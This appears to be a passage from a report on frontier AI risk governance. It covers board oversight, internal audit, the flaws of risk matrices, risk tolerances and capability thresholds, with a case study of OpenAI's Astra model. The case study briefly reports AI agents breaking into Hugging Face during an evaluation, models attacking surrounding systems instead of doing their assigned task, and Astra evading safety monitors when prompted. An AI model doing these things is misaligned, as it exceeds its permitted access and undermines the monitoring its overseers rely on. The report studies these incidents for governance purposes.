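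### How the EU Code of Practice divides responsibility

The European Union put a very similar division into the Code of Practice for its AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but a developer can follow it to show that it complies with the act. Many frontier developers have signed, though Meta refused when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. Under Commitment 8, signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four parts:

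| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
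| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The Code assigns ownership of a risk to the people who create it. For example, a head of research who wants to release a model by March is also responsible for how that model could be misused. She can reduce the risk by changing the training plan, but she also has the strongest reason to understate it. The Code therefore assigns monitoring to an executive who is not responsible for any launch.

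Signatories can choose how to staff and organise their assurance work. But they must document who assesses their risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

### How twelve developers scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, published the most detailed comparison of who does what at AI developers, which they revised in spring 2026. They scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. A framework scored 0% on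 a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may").

The revised version has these results for the overall framework and for four of the criteria on governance:

| Developer | Overall | Named risk owners | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External auditors |
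|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
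| Naver | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

No company does well in all four columns. OpenAI's framework lets a board committee review decisions and the full board reverse them, but it says little about who owns each risk. Microsoft's framework names owners but hardly mentions the board. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audit. Even Microsoft's 50% score rests on a statement that the framework is subject to the company's ordinary internal audit, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork.

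Developers could fix most of these governance gaps quickly. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so developers that lack them can mostly adopt established practices. Copying the best existing practice in risk analysis would yield a score of only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

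At least one developer has become less clear about who is responsible. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that would review its decisions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, which can differ a lot from what they do. Meta gets 0% for a board committee, although its proxy statement assigns the risks of AI development to one. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets 90%, but the score doesn't measure how rigorously its directors ask questions. The scorers also had to use judgement. xAI's score for naming risk owners fell from 75% in the first version of the study to 25% in the revision, apparently without any change in the framework. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and three of the study's four authors also worked on the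 paper by Campos and colleagues that supplied the criteria. The ranking still has some use, but a difference of a few points means little.

Anthropic's row is out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a version without the promise to pause development unilaterally. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all score zero for a board committee. Those scores remain correct for the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, but the four companies have since promised to have such a committee by signing the White House Accord in September 2026.

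### What internal audit is

Schuett uses "internal audit" in a strict sense, for a department that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. Its head, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board, normally through the audit committee, and is independent of the managers whose work the auditors examine. Campos and colleagues add that internal auditors may investigate any process in the company. Many stock exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, require listed companies to have such a department. The term can also mean any check a company carries out on itself, such as a research team testing its own model.

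Internal audit's direct line to the board is valuable because managers at every level have reasons to report success, so bad news tends not to reach the top. Campos and colleagues warn that senior executives may hear only a small part of what they need to know. An internal auditor who finds that a team skipped a safety test can tell the audit committee even if the chief executive would rather wait until after the launch.

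Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors, and skill at catching false expense claims may not help a department prevent a rare catastrophe. He relies more on the argument that auditors at AI developers could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Large developers in California already need an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about catastrophic risk, and an audit department would be a sensible place for it.

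### What auditors would test at a developer

Gomez and colleagues describe three levels that internal auditors could examine: the model, the systems around it and the company's governance.

Audits of the model check whether tests for dangerous skills show what it can really do, and whether its filters withstand people trying to get past them. These audits give the most direct evidence about the danger, but they are expensive, require scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their findings also go out of date quickly because users keep finding new tricks.

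System audits examine, for example, who can access the model's weights or use an unreleased model, whether logs record suspicious activity, and whether anyone responds to alarms. These controls change more slowly than the models do, and auditors with a background in ordinary computer security can do much of the auditing.

Governance audits examine who made a decision, what they knew and whether anyone overrode the rules. They cost the least of the three kinds of audit and stay valid the longest. Suppose an auditor picks a developer's last six releases, including minor updates, and asks for the safety report and signed approval for each. For two releases, the approval is dated before the report. For a third, the evaluators tested a different version of the model from the one customers received. A board would want to know about both problems, and the auditor can find them without knowing anything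 about machine learning.

Audits are harder to time at an AI developer than at a retailer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three of them, and two would probably be outdated by the time the committee read the report. They recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules. For example, auditors might review the committee structure once a year and the filters every quarter or after any large change.

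Auditors also need access to confidential information. Policies and organisation charts will tell them what the company intends to do, but they can learn much more about what it actually does from interviews, incident records, test results and computer logs. However, each additional person with access to this material could leak or steal it. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access for limited periods and keeping the most sensitive material in a secure environment.

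The chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. However well the auditors do their work, the plan is therefore likely to omit any risk that nobody has put in the register. This could easily happen at a developer, since Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk before release.

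### Skill and independence

A fair criticism of internal audit at AI developers is that most auditors don't understand frontier models. Campos and colleagues concede that internal audit teams may lack expertise in technical risks, and note that most industries bring in outside specialists for this reason. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement in which the chief audit executive is an employee who hires specialists for particular jobs. The company then has an audit head who knows it well and has permanent access to it, supported by people who can judge, for example, a test for cyberattack skills.

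This solves only part of the problem, because a company cannot hire expertise that nobody has. If scientists do not yet know how to measure a dangerous skill reliably, even an expert auditor can only confirm that the staff ran the test correctly. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review every year even if its safeguards did not work. Directors who receive a clean audit report should ask whether the auditors checked that the safeguards work or only that staff followed the procedures.

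Internal auditors are still employees. They work alongside the people they audit, may later want a job in another department and, at many AI developers, probably own shares whose value depends on the next release. Schuett accepts that management can capture an internal audit department and, according to Gomez and colleagues, he also thinks it is particularly difficult to keep auditors independent at fast-moving companies still led by their founders. Reporting to the audit committee is not enough if the chief executive sets the chief auditor's pay. The committee should set her pay, decide whether to hire or dismiss her, and meet her regularly without executives present. It would also be wise to pay her in cash rather than shares.

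A company could instead hire an outside firm to do all of its internal audit. Gomez and colleagues think this may make the auditors more independent, but it exposes more sensitive information, and the firm still wants the company to renew its contract. A board probably learns more from an employee with full access than from an outsider who sees only what management sends. But internal auditors write their reports for directors, and people outside the company have much less reason to rely on them.

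### Risks that are hard to own

Assigning a risk to an owner works best when that person controls its causes, but no one person controls the causes of some of the worst risks at an AI developer. It helps to ask what a board could reasonably hold the owner accountable for.

Some dangers arise only when several teams' choices combine. Suppose one team increases the amount of text a model can read at once, another connects the model to laboratory software, and a third loosens a filter that was blocking honest biologists. Each change passes its own review, but together they let a user feed the model a stack of specialist papers and get help with a pathogen that the model could not have given from its training alone. Campos and colleagues use the longer reading span as an example of a risk factor that a developer might not foresee.

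None of the three team leaders can own this risk, because none of them controls the other two. The owner has to be senior to all three, and the natural choice is the executive who approves releases. Six of the twelve companies scored 75% for their rules on making such decisions, so many developers already have a suitable person. The board could demand that the executive's staff test the complete product as users will receive it, and that certain changes, such as new tools or weaker filters, automatically reopen the risk assessment. An auditor could check both. The board could not fairly demand that the executive foresee every combination. Her responsibility should begin before release, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

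An executive can own the risk of outsiders misusing a released model, although this may seem harder because the developer does not control them. A retailer's head of information security does not control hackers either, but she is still responsible for securing the company's systems. A promise of no misuse would be worthless, because the risk's owner could keep it only by luck or by not looking for misuse. Campos and colleagues suggest measures that the owner can influence, such as how many conversations a month get past the safeguards, and propose using logs to track real incidents. A board could also track how long the owner's team takes to close a known gap in the safeguards and whether it can withdraw a model quickly.

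These targets are useful only if someone still owns the risk a year after launch, when the team that built the model has moved on to the next one. The frameworks are weak on this. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere all scored 0% for procedures to pass an incident quickly to someone with the authority to act. The register should name an owner for as long as anyone can use the model. If the company publishes the weights, the owner can do little afterwards, so the board should hold her accountable for the decision to publish and for the evidence she had when she made it.

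The hardest risk to own is one that every competitor adds to. Under several frameworks, developers measure a model's danger against what rivals already offer. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a particular threat. Google DeepMind compares its models with widely available ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

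That reasoning can be correct for each company yet lead to disaster when all of them follow it. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, any one of which would enable a terrorist group to carry out an attack. Withdrawing one model would change almost nothing, since the group would use another. All five risk owners can therefore truthfully tell their boards that their company adds almost no risk, and rate it green in their risk registers, even though the group could not carry out the attack without one of the five models.

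Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, objects to fixed standards because they could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The objection is reasonable, and a board may decide to give it weight, but it should do so deliberately. It can require the risk's owner to measure how much help the model gives compared with having no such model, and to report this figure next to the comparison with rivals. An owner who wants to lower a safeguard because a competitor has done so should have to show evidence of what the competitor did and get the directors' approval. Anthropic's 2025 policy went a little further and promised that in such a case the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

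No risk owner can answer for the combined risk from all developers, because no one at any single company controls it. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among its models' capabilities. A regulator could similarly divide a budget among developers, giving each risk owner a share to stay within, but no regulator has set such a budget.

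## How risks are ranked, and why scores mislead for catastrophes

No regulator sets a risk budget, so each board has to decide which risks deserve the most time and money. Most companies rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, as the retailer did with the theft of its customer records. The calculation is simple enough for anyone to do in a meeting, but it can put an AI developer's gravest risks in the wrong place on the register.

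### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood up one side and impact along the bottom. The risk owner scores each from 1 to 5, and the two scores determine which square the risk falls in. Squares are green where both scores are low, red where both are high and amber in between.

The scores mean nothing until the company defines each one. A hypothetical developer might use the scale below, with green for multiplied scores up to 6, amber for 8 to 12 and red for 15 and up.

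| Score | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 40% to 80% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over $100 million |

Organizations in highway construction, finance and counter-terrorism use risk matrices, and the World Health Organization applies one to disease outbreaks, according to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes their popularity to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and the fact that people can fill them in with little or no data.

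At least one AI developer multiplies scores too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently NVIDIA's, that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to notice or predict. The formula measures severity by how long a hazard lasts and how fast it starts, with no separate term for how many people it harms. The reviewers gave the company 0% for how precisely it defined its method, because they could not see how it arrived at any of the component scores.

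### A rare catastrophe and a common nuisance

Suppose the hypothetical developer's register has two entries. Risk A is that criminals use its model to bring down a power grid, with a 0.5% chance each year of $50 billion in harm. Risk B is a long service outage, with a 50% chance each year of $5 million in refunds and lost sales.

Risk A scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which multiply to 5 and a green rating. Risk B scores 4 and 3, which multiply to 12 and an amber rating. The audit committee will therefore discuss B first and may never reach A. But A's expected loss (its probability times the size of the loss) is $250 million a year, 100 times B's $2.5 million.

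One problem is that the top band gives every loss above $100 million an impact score of 5, so the power grid attack scores the same on impact as an accident costing 1/500 as much. The other problem is that each extra point of impact stands for about ten times more money but raises the overall score only slightly. A 90% chance of losing $50,000 also gets an overall score of 5, although A's expected loss is more than 5,000 times greater. On this grid, a risk with a likelihood below 1% always stays in the green zone, even if it would kill millions of people.

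The scores also distort spending. If the developer makes both risks ten times less likely, it saves $225 million a year in expected losses from A and $2.25 million from B. A's score stays the same, while B's falls from 12 to 6 and its square turns from amber to green, so a manager whose bonus depended on the colours in the register would spend the money on B.

Logarithmic scales are a partial fix. Each point on both scales stands for a factor of ten, the impact scale extends far enough to hold the worst case, and the two scores are added instead of multiplied. If a likelihood of 0.1% to 1% scores 1 and a loss of $10 billion to $100 billion scores 5, then A scores 6. B, with a likelihood above 10% (a score of 3) and a loss below $10 million (a score of 1), scores 4. The two-point difference correctly represents a factor of 100. This fixes the arithmetic, but someone still has to know whether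 the chance of A is 0.5% or 0.005%.

### What Cox proved

Even well-chosen bands can produce results like the one in the example. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the starting point for most criticism of these grids. Its mathematical analysis found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks often end up in the same band, a problem Cox called range compression. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks a higher rating, as it does with B. Choosing scores requires judgement, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

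His most damaging result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour and colleagues set out the simplest case. Take a grid with only two rows and two columns, and measure frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5. A risk that is low on both counts gets a low rating, and one that is high on only one count gets a medium rating. Now suppose that frequency always equals a fixed number minus severity, and let that number be 0.75:

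- A risk with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. It rates as medium, and frequency times severity is 0.065.
- A risk with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.4. It rates as low, and frequency times severity is 0.14.

The second risk is more than twice as large but gets the lower rating. Every medium risk on the line is smaller than every low one, so someone who used this matrix to pick the larger of the two would always be wrong and would do better by tossing a coin.

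Most companies have frequent small losses and rare ruinous ones, partly because they have already worked hard to prevent the ruinous ones. An AI developer's risk register probably fits this pattern better than most, because its risks range from service outages to the use of AI to build weapons.

Cox also set three conditions for a sensible matrix, which the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and impact should not take a risk straight from green to red. Squares that contain risks of equal size should share a colour, at least at the red and green ends. Cox proved that any grid meeting these conditions must have a green bottom row and a green left-hand column, with no red in the next row or column. Only one colouring of a three-by-three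 grid meets them.

A logically consistent risk matrix has to colour the least likely catastrophes green, because its bottom row includes likelihoods all the way down to zero, and even an enormous harm multiplied by a near-zero likelihood is small. A company can colour that corner red anyway, and for a catastrophe this is the safer mistake. But directors could not then tell a 0.5% chance of disaster from a one-in-a-billion chance, because both would be in the same red square.

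### The case for keeping the grid

The risk matrix did better in a test on real risks than Cox's algebra suggests. Vatanpour and colleagues tested his claims on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as his theory requires. The matrix did compress the range of risks, with the green band covering a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3 on their scale. But the actual infections in the medium band carried more risk than those in the low band. Reversed rankings appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

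They concluded that organisations should keep using the matrix to inform decisions, but not to make them. Filling in the grid can get staff to talk about what might go wrong and how ready they are. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, similarly defends matrices because they produce timely results in a workshop and present complicated data clearly, though inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from them. Talbot also objects that Cox's paper used poorly defined scales for consequences. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between users but would not remove range compression, since any band wide enough to be convenient will hold risks of very different sizes.

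Defenders of risk scores are probably right about a retailer's register, because most of a retailer's losses fall within a range that five bands can cover, and a wrong ranking does limited damage before somebody notices. But their defence depends on the committee discussing the score as a first guess, and a committee with fifteen minutes for the whole register sees only the score. An AI developer's board would do better to take catastrophic risks off the common grid and review each one separately, whatever colour the grid would have given it.

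### Whose losses count

The impact scale in the example does not specify who loses the money. Companies often count their own losses, and this choice can change the ranking as much as the width of the bands can.

Suppose the developer is worth $20 billion. If criminals use its model to do $50 billion of damage, the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss from A is no more than $100 million a year. Now add Risk C, a 2% chance each year that a rival's better product reduces the company's value by $10 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million. C is twice as large as A for the company, but A is larger when everyone's losses are counted, and much of what the developer loses under C goes to its rival and the rival's customers. The company's expected loss from A falls further, to $25 million a year, if there is only a one-in-four chance that courts would hold it liable for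 what the criminals did.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He argued that a judgment-proof company, one that cannot pay for all the harm it causes, has too little reason to take care or buy liability insurance, because it will never pay for the harm that exceeds its assets. The largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, but they could also be judgment-proof in a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay that much, and a developer's shares would probably lose much of their value after such a disaster, when it needed money to pay claims.

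Two widely used standards lead to different answers about whose losses belong in the register. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), ISO 31000, the general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI. It also describes risk bearing capacity, a measure of how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. That measure is useful to shareholders, but a company could stay well within its capacity while exposing outsiders to a terrible risk.

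The simplest remedy is to give each risk two impact scores, one for the company and one for everyone else, and never to add or average them. For catastrophic and misuse risks, directors should look first at the score for everyone else.

### Whether expected loss is the right measure

Even when the register counts everyone's losses, people disagree about whether A's expected loss of $250 million is the right number to act on. An average is a good guide to a loss that keeps recurring. B will happen in about half of all years, costing the company roughly $50 million over twenty years. A, by contrast, has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in that time, and the actual loss will be either nothing or $50 billion, not the $250 million average.

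Society can slowly recover from a $50 billion loss, but the deaths of millions from a pathogen are permanent. Critics of expected loss therefore argue that irreversible harm should count for more than its expected loss suggests, or that no benefit can justify a risk of such harm above some probability. They can also point to the value of waiting, since a developer that delays a model can still release it next year, but one that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

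There is also a good argument against giving large disasters extra weight. A government that does so may spend money to prevent one accident with 1,000 deaths when the same money could have prevented a thousand accidents with two deaths each. The victims of the small accidents would have good reason to complain. Anyone who abandons averages needs to explain why a death counts for more when many others die in the same disaster.

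Expected loss can also mislead boards toward too much caution. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability produces a huge expected loss, so an unsupported guess could justify stopping any project. For many AI risks, the probability is close to a guess. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to some possible catastrophes because they have not yet imagined them. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate their probabilities and costs.

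Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis copes poorly with high uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price. They mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures. A board can apply the idea with simple arithmetic. If the true chance of A is ten times lower than the estimate, its expected loss is $25 million, still ten times B's. If it is ten times higher, the expected loss is $2.5 billion. A belongs above B in both cases, even though the directors don't know the size of A. The matrix gets this ranking wrong, although critics and defenders of expected loss would agree on it.

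### Stating a risk tolerance

Instead of ranking risks to decide which need attention, a board can set a tolerance for each kind of risk and ask whether the company is within it. A catastrophic risk can then reach the agenda without having to outrank service outages.

Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance that combines a probability, a severity and a period of time. In their fictional example, the developer accepts less than a 1% chance per year that a model causes more than $500 million in economic damage. Risk modelling in the example shows that once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer needs a particular level of security to stay within that limit. They concede that linking a test score to a probability of harm is still difficult.

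Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the probability of a failure that would prevent an American airliner from continuing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. It treats a risk above one in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Many industries require companies between two such limits to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This requirement avoids the main defect of a single limit, which is that a company has no reason to reduce the risk further once it meets the limit.

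Koessler and colleagues think a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable. But a limit also gives people an incentive to produce low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are unreliable enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions about AI for now, but not determine them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five companies on setting a risk tolerance, and gave xAI 57%, Meta 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. Only xAI received any credit for expressing a tolerance entirely in numbers, and none of the five received any for how it chose its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's whole framework only 16%, so a developer can evidently state a number without much of a system behind it.

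### Curves of frequency against consequence

A single limit covers one size of disaster. Nuclear engineers wanted to limit small and large accidents at once, so in 1967 Reginald Farmer, a British safety specialist, proposed drawing a line on a graph with accident size along the bottom and frequency up the side. In the version that counts deaths, called an F/N diagram, the line shows the highest acceptable frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N).

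A regulator might accept accidents that kill ten or more people with a probability of one in 1,000 a year, and accidents that kill 1,000 or more with a probability of one in 100,000. The permitted frequency then falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold. A more cautious regulator could draw a steeper line and permit the larger accident only once in 10 million years. The slope depends on how much weight the regulator gives to very large harms, which is also what people disagree about over expected loss. Colouring the squares of a risk matrix involves the same decision, but the matrix doesn't make it explicit.

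According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators who limit deaths seem to use several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single pair. The curve would also help a developer because, unlike the matrix, it has no top band, so directors could see the estimated chance of an attack that kills 50 people, California's threshold, beside the chance of one that kills 50,000.

To place a plant on the graph, engineers trace the ways it could fail and estimate the probability of each step, partly from records of how often pumps and valves break. Developers have no such records for a terrorist's use of a model, and attackers, unlike equipment, change their methods when they meet a safeguard. A curve for misuse risk would therefore have very wide margins of error, which a board should insist on seeing. The curve would be most useful for making the risk owner write down an estimate for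 the largest harms, instead of just scoring them "5" as a matrix allows.

### Capability thresholds

Developers have mostly avoided these estimates by using capability thresholds. A threshold doesn't depend on the probability of harm or a ranking of risks, so a developer's duties begin when a model reaches it, even if the chance of disaster seems tiny. In this respect, thresholds suit catastrophes much better than the matrix does.

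Capability thresholds have a weakness, which is that capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Developers seem to have set their thresholds by asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, while neglecting how likely that harm is. These thresholds can be too strict where society has good defences. They can also be too lax where two that look alike correspond to very different amounts of danger, since nobody has converted them into a common unit.

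They recommend combining the methods. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to set capability thresholds and matching safeguards, and rely mainly on the thresholds for day-to-day decisions. This is a sensible division of work because testing capability is easier than estimating risk. But it depends on the company having decided what it will do next before a model reaches the threshold.

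### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each area of danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and one at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, OpenAI treats a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
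- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists required safeguards for the High level. The April 2025 version had no such list for the Critical level and instead told the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, describes this gap.

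The gap mattered sooner than OpenAI may have expected. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level.

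The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

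After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It also began to rewrite the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

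OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". When OpenAI tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests checked whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

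Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, criticised OpenAI for designating Astra Critical without first updating the framework to specify the safeguards for that level. It wrote that the company was improvising measures when it should have been applying an existing standard, but credited OpenAI with recognising the problem on 18 August. The campaign also noted that OpenAI had published a second, weaker document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. This document omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level, so breaking that promise may not expose OpenAI to California's penalties.

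Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The company can argue that it restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place, and that its posts describe the protections. But it paused only part of its development, and describing what it did for one model is different from setting a standard that the model had to meet. The criticism therefore seems fair. Still, the threshold made OpenAI delay valuable work before anyone had used Astra for a catastrophic attack, which a score of 5 in a green square would not have done.

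A harder problem is that "sufficiently" is not defined by a number. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a key control indicator and a large improvement, but without a stated risk tolerance, nobody can tell whether it is high enough. Monitoring, another safeguard, had also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

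OpenAI has since added more checks. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It also described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

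OpenAI's April 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for models that reach its Critical thresholds in cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, or AI self-improvement. In all three areas, it called for halting development until OpenAI had specified them. Any board with a similar framework should have management write the missing standards, and state how much risk is meant to remain once they are met, before a model approaches those thresholds.

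## Why a developer's own ranking of its risks can be wrong

A board has to decide whether to believe management's estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. The estimate can be wrong because the staff who produce it may gain from a low score or may have no way of finding out the true one. The board can reduce the first problem by changing who does the scoring and what the company pays them for, but the second affects honest assessors as much as dishonest ones.

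### Banks that rated their own risks

The best evidence on self-interest comes from banking. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The estimate determined how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) a bank needed for each loan. A bank that rated its borrowers as safer could therefore hold less capital and lend more.

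Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this affected the estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach and moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks could lend to the same company when only one would save capital by rating it as safe. Both had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

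The loans with the lower estimates were no safer. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the others. The banks also charged more interest on the lower-estimate loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests they knew about risks their reported estimates left out. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

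A developer's ranking of its own risks could be wrong without anyone lying. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the reform's new rules, but the errors were larger for loans banks made after the reform than for loans they made just before it. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a good result.

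The banks understated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Uneven errors like these can put a large risk below a small one in a ranking, whereas the order would still be right if every score were a quarter too low. At an AI developer, the scores most likely to be too low are probably those that would delay a launch if they were accurate.

Evidence from American banks supports this. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied large loans made jointly by several banks, which each rated the same borrower at the same time. They compared 15 banks' risk estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for each loan. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and across whole portfolios the gap between them and banks with more capital reached one percentage point. The gap was wider for loans to private companies, about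 which outsiders know less.

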